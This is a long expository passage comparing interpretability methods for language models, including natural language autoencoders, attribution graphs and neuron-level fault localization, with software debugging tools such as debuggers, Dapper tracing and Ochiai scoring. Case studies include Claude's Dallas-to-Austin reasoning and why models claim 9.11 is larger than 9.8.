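In 2026 Anthropic published two methods that skip the dictionary of latents and produce words directly. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation vector $h$ and writes a description $z$ in English. The other, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to produce the original vector:

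$$h\;\longrightarrow\; z\;\longrightarrow\;\hat{h},\qquad \text{loss}=\lVert h-\hat{h}\rVert^2$$

The loss doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable. The team therefore started both copies off with Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the preceding text. In some early runs without this preparation, the descriptions became garbled while the reconstruction kept improving. With it, the descriptions stayed readable and the final versions captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. Paraphrasing a description or translating it into French made the reconstruction only slightly worse, so the reconstructor seems to rely on the words' ordinary meanings.

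The team also tested whether editing a description would change the model's behaviour. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The description at the end of the line mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had already planned its rhyme. They changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, adjusted related words to match, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. When they steered the model using the difference between the two resulting vectors, it ended the couplet on "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

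That result might only mean that the edit had promoted the word "mouse", so another experiment matters more. The model's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number. When the team changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered with the difference, the model gave odd numbers much more often. The edit did not specify which number to output, so this is fairly good evidence that the description had captured information the model was using.

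The descriptions also contain many false statements. For a text on Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that statements were more likely to be true if they recurred across neighbouring tokens. They could check these statements against the text, but nobody has a similar way to check statements about what the model believes or intends.

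The loss helps explain the errors. Training rewards a description for singling out one activation among many, and a description can do that while getting particular facts wrong. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test in which a scoring model compared the correct description of an activation with eight rivals, for each of 40 conversations. The scoring model ranked the correct description higher in all 320 comparisons when the rivals described other activations. When the rivals were fluent descriptions of the same activation with one, two or four claims falsified, it did so in only 56% to 64% of comparisons, against 50% expected from chance.

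More training may not rid the descriptions of false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false statements stayed roughly flat during training, but Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that the standard method added more and more unsupported details. In Chen's alternative, the reconstructor models the whole range of activations that would fit a description, which slowed the growth of these details on three families of open models. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, also reduced the number of false claims. They found that although every measure improved at first, long training could make the descriptions less useful for some auditing tasks.

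Anthropic's other method, the Jacobian lens, gets its names from the model's vocabulary. Tokens are the one place where a language model does have something like a symbol table, because its engineers made a list that assigns a piece of text to each token number. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, describes a way of carrying those names back into the middle layers. The researchers measure how a small change to the residual stream at layer $\ell$ would alter the final layer, at the same token and at all later ones. They average this effect over a thousand prompts to get a matrix $J_\ell$, and then apply the model's own scoring matrix $W_U$:

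$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell)=\text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The result is a ranked list of the tokens that an activation tends to make the model produce, now or later. In one test, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, and "Soccer" appeared high on the list just before the model answered "Soccer". When they replaced only the soccer direction with the rugby direction, the model answered "Rugby".

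A name from the lens has a more precise meaning than most labels because it refers to a measured effect on the model's output. But the lens can name only a small part of what the activations contain. Each direction corresponds to a single token, and many concepts need several. In about the first third of the layers, the lists are mostly uninterpretable. The vocabulary also has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so an activation has no unique breakdown into named directions, as in the example with French, chess and tax. The researchers address this by allowing only a few directions at a time, usually no more than 25, which together account for at most 10% of the variation in the activations.

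The small part of a concept's vector that the lens can express has a disproportionate influence on the model's answers. The researchers split the vectors for various concepts into this part, typically 6% to 7% of the variation, and the remainder. Swapping the expressible part moved the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. The lens may therefore cover much of what matters to an engineer who wants to predict a model's output, although it leaves most of the network's activity unnamed.

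### Names that mislead programmers

Programmers know that names in software are often untrustworthy, but the objection from designed semantics assumes they can be trusted. In his 1976 essay *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, the AI researcher Drew McDermott complained about "wishful mnemonics." A researcher would write the main loop of a program, call it `UNDERSTAND`, and then treat the name as evidence that the program understood something. McDermott suggested calling the loop `G0034` instead and seeing whether anybody could still be persuaded that the program understood anything.

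John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, extends the point to whole families of AI systems in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*. His example is a well-known diagram from the study of causation, in which the season affects both the rain and the sprinkler, either of which can make the pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery. The words make the diagram look easy to interpret, but the mathematics doesn't use them. The calculations would come out the same if the words were replaced with random strings, or with words about sleep and exercise. Wentworth argues that checking whether a node labelled "tree" represents trees is no easier than checking whether a neuron does. He even sees an advantage in neural networks, because their units have no labels that could mislead people into thinking they know more than they do.

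A commenter on the post agreed with the main point but thought the title too strong, because a diagram with five unlabelled nodes is much easier to work out than a network with 5,000 unlabelled parameters. The two would be equally hopeless to work out only if the diagram were also enormous.

Wentworth is right that a word next to a node proves nothing, but in ordinary software the word usually comes with other evidence. Suppose a programmer at the shop moved delivery charges into a separate variable last year, so `order_total` no longer includes them and the name is out of date. An engineer can discover this by reading the line that computes it, the tests, the documentation, or the record of who changed the line and why, or by asking the person who wrote it. These sources describe what somebody meant the code to do, independently of the name. A debugger is useful because a specification supports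 the names it prints. A neuron's label is supported only by the neuron's observed behaviour and whatever experiments the researcher has run.

### A microprocessor with every value recorded

A specification helps only someone who can consult it, as Jonas and Kording (2017) showed in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* They wanted to know whether neuroscience's standard methods would work on a system that people already understood completely. They chose the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. Another team had photographed the chip's silicon under a microscope and reconstructed its wiring, which yielded a simulation of all 3,510 transistors. The simulation recorded the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, about 1.5 GB for each second of activity. Jonas and Kording used it to run the games *Donkey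 Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

One of their experiments closely resembled ablation. They disabled each transistor in turn by forcing it to stay on, then checked whether each game still drew its first picture. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, 200 stopped two, 186 stopped exactly one, and 1,565 made no difference. (The published counts add up to one transistor too many.) The 186 transistors belong to simple circuits, such as ones that add two numbers, which one game happened to need during start-up and the others didn't. Calling some of them "*Donkey Kong* transistors" would therefore be wrong, even though the label would fit the experiment's results.

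The researchers also looked for transistors whose activity followed the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, much as a labelling system looks for text on which a neuron fires. Several were much more active at particular brightness levels, but none of those they examined directly helped set the brightness. Another method reduced the whole chip's activity to six patterns over time, some of which closely followed the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. But Jonas and Kording could identify the patterns only because they had a list of 25 signals whose purposes they already knew. A method for inferring which regions influence each other correctly identified some connections but missed others, including one from the accumulator, which stores the results of arithmetic, to the other registers.

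The chip's engineers had designed its semantics throughout, specifying every register and adder. Even with a perfect recording, the analysis did not come close to recovering that description. A researcher with hooks on every component of a language model is in roughly the same position. The study also suggests why labels for single units work poorly. The chip's meaningful parts are registers and adders, each made of many transistors, and a single transistor has no meaning that would fit in a label.

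Jonas and Kording left open whether someone could work out the chip from its activity. They describe their use of the methods as naive, and they ran only the games on the chip, simulating the first ten seconds of each. They thought disabling transistors would have been far more informative if they had also controlled exactly which instructions the chip was running. Interpretability researchers can do something close to this, because they can write any prompt and compare two that differ by a word. They also look for directions across many neurons, which resemble registers more than single transistors do.

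Jonas and Kording thought that better theories would have helped them most in understanding the microprocessor. If they had known that it contains adders, they could have searched for one. Any electrical engineering student knows this, but no textbook lists the parts a language model should contain, so researchers have to propose candidates themselves.

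## Stepping through and tracing a single computation

To explain how a model got from a particular prompt to a particular answer, a researcher needs accurate labels for the model's components and also needs to know which components affected which. Software engineers get the second kind of information about a program from a debugger or a trace.

### How Google traces a request

A single Google web search can involve thousands of machines and many services, each maintained by a different team. An engineer who knows only that a search was slow may be unable to guess which service was responsible. *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) describes the system Google built to find out.

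The example in the Dapper paper has five servers. Server A receives a user's request and calls B and C. B can answer at once, but C has to call D and E first. Dapper gives the request one trace ID and records each call as a span, which has a readable name, its own ID and the ID of its parent span. When C calls D, Google's shared communication library passes the IDs along and records the start and end times. Matching each span with its parent then gives a tree of the calls. The instrumentation's core is small, under 1,000 lines of C++, because nearly all of Google's programs use the same few libraries.

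Engineers decided where one service ends and the next begins, and the software logged the link from C to D during the call. Dapper can still lose track of a request when a program hands over work in a non-standard way, and it has sometimes linked unrelated events. Programmers had to pass the IDs on by hand in 73 out of thousands of applications.

Sigelman and colleagues contrast Dapper with "black-box" tracing, which attaches no IDs. A black-box system records only which messages passed between which servers and when, and uses statistics to infer which messages belong to the same request. It works without changes to the programs, but needs more data to be accurate.

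### Reading the prediction at each layer

LM-Debugger offers something similar to stepping through a program, with layers in place of lines of code. A language model normally scores its vocabulary only once, after the last layer. Geva and colleagues apply the same scoring matrix $E$ to the residual stream before and after the MLP in every layer $\ell$:

$$p^{\ell}=\text{softmax}(E\,x^{\ell}),\qquad \tilde{p}^{\ell}=\text{softmax}(E\,\tilde{x}^{\ell})$$

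The softmax function turns scores into probabilities. Comparing the two results shows how the MLP changed the prediction. The tool also lists the ten neurons that contributed most to the update and the words each one promotes.

Geva and colleagues traced a version of GPT-2 with 24 layers on the words "This book is for". The next word could give a purpose ("sale") or a person ("beginners"), and the trace shows the model moving from one to the other:

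| Layer | Top tokens after the MLP's update |
|---|---|
| 4 | example, the, instance, all |
| 10 | the, sale, a, example |
| 15 | sale, anyone, the, ages |
| 20 | anyone, beginners, adults, readers |

The user can also change values, as in a debugger. Switching a neuron off sets its activation to zero, and switching it on sets its activation to that of the layer's most dominant neuron. Given "My wife is working as a", GPT-2 ranked "nurse", "teacher" and "waitress" highest. Switching on two neurons that promote words about software changed the top predictions to "software", "programmer", "consultant" and "developer".

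The trace follows the order in which the model's layers actually run, but the words it shows at each layer are an interpretation. Scoring the vocabulary at layer 4 gives the prediction the model would make if it skipped all the later layers, although it always runs them. LM-Debugger also doesn't break down what the attention heads do, so it can show that the prediction changed but not which earlier word caused the change.

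### Why one token and not another

OpenAI's Transformer Debugger works backwards from the output. The user picks the token the model produced and an alternative to compare it with. OpenAI demonstrated the tool on a GPT-2 small task with sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The model should continue with "Mary", and "John" is the natural alternative. Some components promote any name, so their effects on "Mary" and "John" roughly cancel out in the comparison, which leaves the components that distinguish between the names.

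The tool identifies neurons, attention heads and autoencoder latents that contributed to the choice, shows automatically written descriptions of them, and traces connections between them. The user can then intervene in the forward pass to see whether the choice changes. She can also ask why an attention head attended to a particular token.

The most direct way to measure a component's contribution is to ablate it, but ablating every neuron in GPT-2 XL separately would take 307,200 runs. Researchers often use gradients to get an estimate more cheaply. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes as an activation changes slightly. After one forward pass, a single backward pass through the network gives the gradients for all the neurons at once. The estimated contribution of neuron $i$ to the log-probability of a token is its activation times its gradient:

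$$\text{contribution}_i\approx a_i\cdot\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial a_i}$$

If a neuron has an activation of 2.0 and a gradient of 0.15, its estimated contribution is 0.30. Setting the neuron to zero should therefore lower the log-probability by about 0.30, which multiplies the probability by $e^{-0.30}\approx 0.74$. A token with a probability of 50% would drop to about 37%.

This estimate assumes that the gradient stays at 0.15 from 2.0 down to zero, but many functions in a network level off. Suppose the neuron's effect on the log-probability is $2.12\tanh(a)$, which rises steeply near zero and flattens out as $a$ grows. The gradient at 2.0 is again 0.15, so the estimate is still 0.30. The true drop is $2.12\tanh(2.0)\approx 2.04$, nearly seven times the estimate, and the token's probability would fall from 50% to about 6.5%. An ablation would reveal this difference.

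### Building an attribution graph

A list of contributions doesn't show the route by which each component affected the output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, Anthropic, March 2025) explains how to build an attribution graph, which is meant to reconstruct that route and is the closest counterpart so far to Dapper's tree.

They start by training a substitute for the model's MLPs, called a cross-layer transcoder. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder takes in what enters an MLP and predicts what comes out, so it imitates a step of the computation. Its units, which the researchers call features, are mostly inactive, like an autoencoder's latents. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and all later ones:

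$$a^{\ell}=\text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}),\qquad \hat{y}^{\ell}=\sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell}W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

Here $a^{\ell}$ holds the feature activations at layer $\ell$, and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the predicted MLP output. JumpReLU sets any activation below a threshold to zero. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, had 30 million features, of which an average of 235 were active at each token.

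Replacing the MLPs' outputs with these predictions produces a replacement model. For an 18-layer research model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original 50% of the time. The test used only tokens that the original had predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, to exclude easy cases. The transcoder for Haiku was less accurate, with a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the research model.

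The researchers therefore correct the replacement model for each prompt. At each layer and token, they add an error node equal to the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's prediction. They also fix the attention patterns (the weights that attention heads give to earlier tokens) and the scaling factors at their values from the original run. The corrected model produces exactly the same output as the original, but only because the error nodes make up for the transcoder's mistakes. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that the match holds only for the prompt used to compute the errors.

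The graph's nodes are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the error nodes and the candidate output tokens. Fixing the attention patterns and scaling factors makes the direct effect of one feature on another linear. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is again an activation times a gradient, and the edges into a feature add up to its total input $h_t$:

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t},\qquad h_t=\sum_s A_{s\to t}$$

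For example, a feature for Texas might receive 4.0 from a feature for Dallas, 1.5 from a feature for "state" and 0.5 from an error node, for a total input of 6.0. Because the gradients in these sums don't change with the activations, functions that level off cause no error. *ADAG* (2026), which describes a tool for labelling such graphs automatically, gives a similar result for a related method, in which activation times gradient, summed over the whole residual stream at any layer, equals the output score exactly. In both cases the arithmetic is exact for the replacement model, which may still differ from the original in how it reaches the answer.

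Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so the researchers prune it. They ignore the signs of the edges and rescale them so that the inputs to each node add up to 1. With the results in a matrix $A$, the influence of every node on every other along paths of any length is

$$B=A+A^2+A^3+\cdots=(I-A)^{-1}-I$$

The term $A^2$ covers two-step paths, $A^3$ covers three-step paths, and so on. By default, the algorithm keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges. The pruned graph can still contain hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so researchers group related features by hand into "supernodes" before reading it.

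### From Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might first identify the state as Texas and then recall its capital, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) found evidence of both. In the attribution graph, features for Dallas promoted features for Texas, which combined with "say a capital" features to promote "say Austin". The graph also showed a shortcut directly from Dallas to "say Austin".

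Since the graph describes the replacement model, the team tested it by intervening in Haiku itself. They suppressed each group of features by setting its activations to a negative multiple of their usual values. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model output other state capitals instead. When they suppressed "say a capital", the output was no longer a capital.

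They then suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento". This is the strongest test because the graph predicted one specific new answer, whereas almost any disruption might have made the model stop answering "Austin".

Ameisen and colleagues point out that part of this agreement is automatic. The experiments use the same fixed attention patterns as the graph, so a direct effect of one feature on another is almost certain to appear. Effects further along the chain, especially on the output, are the informative ones. The researchers usually tried an intervention over several ranges of layers and used the range with the largest effect, which makes a positive result easier to get.

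The same method, applied to the sum 36 + 59, produced a graph in which one route found the last digit from 6 and 9 while another estimated the size of the total. Together the two routes gave 95. Suppressing the features for 6 made Haiku answer 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. That fits with separate routes, but by the same logic suppressing the features for 9 should have produced 92, and it produced 91.

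Arithmetic also gave the team an unusual chance to check their labels, because they could run all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. They found many mistakes. For example, they had labeled a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 as a feature for any total ending in 5.

### Where the graphs fail

Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples are successes. Many of the failures occur because the graphs treat attention patterns as fixed. For example, when a prompt mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", the model continues with "Sally". The graph traces this output to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't explain why the model attended to that word. In simpler models, attention heads do this by finding the word that followed "Aunt" last time, a step the graph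 omits.

Error nodes cause other traces to fail. When the team gave Haiku a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals, the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, which have no inputs, so the team couldn't trace the refusal back to its cause.

Ameisen and colleagues measure these gaps with two scores. The replacement score is the share of the prompt's influence on the output that travels entirely through features. The completeness score gives partial credit by measuring the share of the input to the important nodes that doesn't come from errors. For one representative prompt on the 18-layer model, the scores were 0.61 and 0.80.

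They also compared the graph's predictions with real ablations on 20 prompts. The predicted influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect, where 1 would mean identical rankings. In a separate test, they made the same change in the original model and its replacement. The effects were fairly similar one layer later (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over the following layers. A graph is therefore better evidence for a link between nearby layers than for a chain of links across many layers.

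The replacement model can also get the right answer by different steps than the original model. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a transcoder trained separately for each layer gave a graph with a chain of seven Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder reduced them all to features in layer 1. This makes the graph easier to read, but it hides a sequence the original model may use, in which Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthen each other.

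*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the problem on a small network whose workings were known because the researchers set its weights by hand. The network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true if exactly one of its inputs is true. Its first layer computes the XORs and its second layer combines the results. When the penalty for active features was high enough, the transcoder reproduced every output perfectly using only first-layer features, as if the network had needed only one step. Training encourages this because activating another feature in a later layer adds more to the penalty than letting an already active feature write to that layer. The researchers also found preliminary signs of the same problem in real language models.

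### Testing the tracers in 2026

Researchers outside Anthropic can now build and display these graphs with *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library that also lets users set features to chosen values. Anthropic credits the library to two of its research fellows, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski. Neuronpedia has published replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind.

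Tracing a prompt is quick once a transcoder exists. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* reports times from a few seconds for a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model to a minute or two for a 14-billion-parameter one. Training the transcoder takes much longer. Ameisen and colleagues estimate about 210 hours on one high-end GPU for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, and about 3,844 hours for a larger transcoder on the 9-billion-parameter version. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) describes a method for grouping features with language models, which may remove some of the manual work. Its developers tested it on 15 reference graphs from a single model, and it doesn't yet account for where in the prompt a feature is active or how influence flows between features.

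The analyst chooses how much to prune, and this choice affects the result. In *CIRCUS*, Parekh (2026) pruned the same graphs with nine settings and compared the edges that remained. The average overlap, measured as the number of edges two versions share divided by the number that appear in either, was 0.33 for Gemma-2-2B and 0.35 for Llama-3.2-1B. Two versions with 100 edges each would have an overlap of 0.33 if they shared 50. Parekh chose settings to cut different parts of the graph, so versions researchers produce in practice may agree more closely.

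Edges that survived every setting did seem to matter. In a separate test with three settings, Parekh replaced the activations of the nodes on those edges with activations from a prompt with a different answer. This moved the output towards the other answer by 19.4 on average, compared with 6.8 for the same number of random nodes and 34.2 for all the nodes that survived at least one setting. These tests used only small models and short factual prompts.

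A graph might also depend on how the prompt is phrased. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tests this for circuits traced over whole sets of prompts that ask a model to rate text. In one comparison, the circuits traced before and after rewording the instruction overlapped by 74.9%. Circuits from two halves of the same data overlapped by only 65% to 70%, and random circuits by less than 5%, so the rewording made little difference.

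Changing the model itself makes a larger difference. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) reports experiments that altered one fact in a model's weights but kept the old transcoder. On prompts about that fact, the replacement score fell by about 0.3, while the completeness score fell by only about 0.06. The paper attributes the gap to the error nodes, which make up for what the transcoder can no longer predict. Scores on prompts about other facts hardly changed. Engineers have a similar problem when they debug a new version of a program with the old version's symbol table.

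Even when the parts of a circuit have been named, much of the model's behaviour can depend on parts that nobody has interpreted. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) discusses work by Marks and colleagues, who built circuits from autoencoder latents. They measured faithfulness by setting everything outside a circuit to its average value and checking how much of the model's behaviour remained. The circuits they interpreted scored only 0.21, and removing the error nodes from the residual stream severely disrupted the model.

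### Calls and contributions

In Google's example with five servers, B never calls D, so an engineer who sees that D was slow can rule out a call from B as the cause. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs, and each adds to a residual stream that all later components read. *MechRL* (2026) counts roughly 32,000 edges between them. Almost every component is linked to every later one, so the researcher has to decide which contributions are small enough to ignore, and the resulting graph depends on that cut-off.

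Attribution graphs are closer to black-box tracing than to Dapper, because researchers infer the important links afterwards. They infer them partly from a substitute model, whose features are learned in training, whereas engineers choose the boundaries between software services. But researchers can rerun the prompt and suppress a different suspected cause each time. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat a graph as a set of hypotheses about the original model until they have tested them by intervening in that model.

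## Locating the cause of a wrong answer

An attribution graph shows which parts of a model contributed to an answer, whether or not the answer was right. An engineer debugging a wrong answer has the narrower task of finding which part must change to correct it. In the shop's software, the line that adds up the basket contributes to every total, including the wrong ones, but the line itself may be correct.

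### Ranking lines of code by suspicion

Software engineers have partly automated this search. In spectrum-based fault localization, a tool runs a program's tests and records which lines each test executed. It then gives every line a suspiciousness score, which is high for lines that ran often in failing tests and rarely in passing ones. A common choice is the Ochiai score:

$$\text{score}=\frac{e_f}{\sqrt{(e_f+n_f)\,(e_f+e_s)}}$$

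Here $e_f$ is the number of failing tests that ran the line, $n_f$ the number of failing tests that didn't, and $e_s$ the number of passing tests that ran it. Suppose the shop has ten tests for its checkout, and four of them fail:

| What the line does | Failing tests that ran it (of 4) | Passing tests that ran it (of 6) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds the voucher discount | 4 | 1 | $4/\sqrt{4\times5}=0.89$ |
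| Adds up the basket | 4 | 6 | $4/\sqrt{4\times10}=0.63$ |
| Charges a gift card | 1 | 2 | $1/\sqrt{4\times3}=0.29$ |
| Applies the staff discount | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The engineer reads the top line first and finds that it rounds discounts down to whole euros instead of to the nearest cent. The one passing test that ran the line used a voucher for exactly €5, so the mistake didn't affect the discount.

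The score only measures a correlation. A harmless line that always runs just before the faulty one gets the same 0.89, and the engineer can tell them apart by reading both because she knows what rounding a discount should do. The method also needs tests whose correct answers someone has specified, and a definite yes or no on whether each line ran.

### Neurons that always run

In a neural network, the parts that run don't differ from test to test, because every neuron computes a number for every input. If a tool counted computing a number as running, then with four failing and six passing tests every neuron would score 0.63, the same as the line that adds up the basket.

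*DeepFault* (Eniser, Gerasimou and Sen, 2019) got around this by counting a neuron as executed when its activation exceeds a threshold. The score then depends on the threshold, a setting that lines of code don't need. For example, a neuron might have activations of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3 on the failing inputs, 0.6 on one passing input and close to zero on the other five. It would score 0.75 with a threshold of 0.5 and 0.89 with a threshold of 0.25.

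Eniser and colleagues tried the method on small image classifiers. They took pictures that a network classified correctly and slightly changed the pixels to increase the activations of the most suspicious neurons. On a handwritten-digit network with five layers of 30 neurons, increasing the activation of the neuron with the highest Ochiai score for each digit cut accuracy to 16%, compared with 59% for a randomly chosen neuron. On networks for colour photographs, only two of their three scoring formulas beat random choice.

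These results show that the top-ranked neurons strongly influence the output, but not that they caused the original mistakes. Testing that would require changing the neurons and checking whether the network then got the failing pictures right. Eniser and colleagues also warn that finding one defective neuron "has limited value", because the output combines the effects of many. They look for a set of neurons instead, which depends on the formula used to rank them. *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) reports that the formulas Ochiai and Barinel often flagged the same neurons, while Tarantula flagged different ones.

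Some faults in AI systems are ordinary software bugs in the program that defines a network's layers and trains it. *DeepLocalize* (2021) looks for these bugs by monitoring the network as it runs, and engineers can fix any it finds by editing the code. The problem is harder when the program is correct but the trained weights still produce a wrong answer.

### Why 9.11 came out bigger than 9.8

Many language models have output the false statement that 9.11 is larger than 9.8. In October 2024, Meng, Huang and colleagues at Transluce used this mistake to demonstrate their Monitor interface on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

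The session starts when a user asks the model which number is bigger and gets the wrong answer. Monitor can then list neurons in two ways. The activation view lists the neurons that fired strongly, with their descriptions. The attribution view lists the neurons that contributed most to a part of the answer the user selects, as estimated with gradients. The attribution view is more useful for finding the cause, since a neuron can fire strongly without affecting the answer.

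Either list is too long to read comfortably, so Monitor groups neurons with similar descriptions into clusters, and a feature called a linter flags clusters whose topics don't seem to belong in the conversation. In software, a linter is a program that scans code for suspicious patterns, such as an unused variable. Its rules come from people who know how the programming language works, while Monitor's linter relies only on the neurons' descriptions.

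In this case the flagged clusters concerned the attacks of 11 September, gravity and Bible verses. These topics might have come up because Americans write the date of the attacks as 9/11, falling objects accelerate at 9.8 metres per second squared, and a Bible reference such as 9:11 names a chapter and a verse. Dates and verses, unlike gravity, could also explain the mistake, because 11 September comes after 8 September and verse 11 comes after verse 8.

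The researchers then set 500 neurons to zero, about one in 900 of the model's MLP neurons, and the model gave the right answer. Because one corrected answer is weak evidence, they also tested the model on 1,280 comparisons. The unaltered model got 55% right, barely better than guessing between two numbers. Zeroing random neurons left accuracy at 54% to 57%, while zeroing the Bible-verse neurons raised it to 76%. For a combined set of neurons, the write-up gives 79% in its table and 77% in its text.

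If the comparisons were independent, chance would typically move the 55% by about 1.4 percentage points. The rise to 76% is therefore real, and the spread among the random controls is about what noise would produce. It is much less clear whether the other clusters added anything, since removing the combined set raised accuracy only one or three points more than removing the Bible verses alone, depending on which figure is right. With either set removed, the model still got more than a fifth of the comparisons wrong.

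Meng and colleagues list several reasons for caution. One cluster about climbing looked relevant but turned out not to be. It would have been just as easy to explain, because a 5.11 is harder than a 5.9 on the American scale of climbing grades. A plausible description is therefore weak evidence that a cluster matters, and the Bible verses have stronger support only because someone removed them and measured the result. The researchers also say they may have overfitted by choosing neurons that suit these particular comparisons and not others.

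Their most serious caveat is that suppressing any distracting activity might help, whatever its subject. The random controls don't fully rule this out, because neurons chosen at random are probably not very active on a question about decimals, so zeroing them removes little activity. A stronger control would zero neurons that were as active as the Bible-verse ones but concerned another subject. If that also raised accuracy to around 76%, the improvement would not be specific to the Bible-verse neurons.

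A reader who commented on *Introducing Transluce*, the founders' announcement of the lab, reported fixing a different mistake in the same way. Llama had answered that "berry" contains no letter r. Monitor showed clusters about currency and Indian cities, apparently because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees. When the reader suppressed those neurons, the model answered that there were two. This is a single anecdote without controls, but here too an irrelevant reading of an ambiguous string seemed to interfere with the answer.

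### Other explanations for the same mistake

Researchers have proposed at least three other causes of the error, one of which is how models represent numbers. In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024), Levy and Geva asked Llama 3 8B to compare pairs of whole numbers below 1,000 that differed in one digit, such as 121 and 171. If the model stored each number as a quantity, it should have confused close pairs most often, but closeness made no significant difference. They suggest that the model represents numbers digit by digit. A model that treats the parts of a decimal separately could easily compare the 8 in 9.8 with the 11 in 9.11 and conclude that 9.11 is larger.

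*Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the related mistake about 9.11 and 9.9 to how the numbers are split into tokens. The model often receives 9.11 as "9", "." and "11", and 9.9 as "9", "." and "9", and on this account it compares the last tokens. Neither explanation requires neurons about the Bible, but such neurons could still contribute, since associations with verse numbers might strengthen a tendency to read the 11 as a whole number.

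A third explanation is the format of the question. Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, reports that the same model compared 9.8 and 9.11 incorrectly in a question-and-answer format but correctly in a simpler one. He copied the output of the attention heads in layer 10 from a correct run into a failing run, and the answer became correct. Doing the same in layers 9 and 11 didn't work, and copying whole layers produced gibberish. According to Sandoval, the fix required at least eight of the layer's 16 even-numbered heads, and any eight worked.

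The evidence for this is weaker than the reported success rate suggests. Sandoval reports 1,000 successes out of 1,000 trials, but he set the model to always choose the most probable token, so the trials were close to one trial repeated 1,000 times. Only two of the five pairs of numbers he tested produced the error in the question-and-answer format, and the repair worked on one. The paper is also inconsistent about which format fails, because an appendix presents a question-and-answer prompt as the one that works.

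He observed that the correct and incorrect runs first diverged clearly at layer 25, where their predicted tokens began to differ, but no change at that layer repaired the answer. Ordinary software often crashes in a similar way. The program stops at a line that uses a missing value, but the mistake is in an earlier line that should have set it. If his observation holds up, it matters for debugging because reading a model's prediction layer by layer can locate the first visible symptom and miss the cause.

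The fault may also lie in how the model uses a comparison it has already made. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, asked models to compare numbers in different notations, such as $5.7\times10^2$ and 580. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered correctly 55% of the time, but a probe of its activations identified the larger number 95% of the time. Two other models, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, almost always named whichever number came second, so searching them for broken number neurons would have missed the cause. Yuchi and colleagues caution that a probe shows what information is present, not whether the model uses it. Their task also differs from comparing 9.8 with 9.11, and the models they tested made no mistakes when both numbers were in the same notation.

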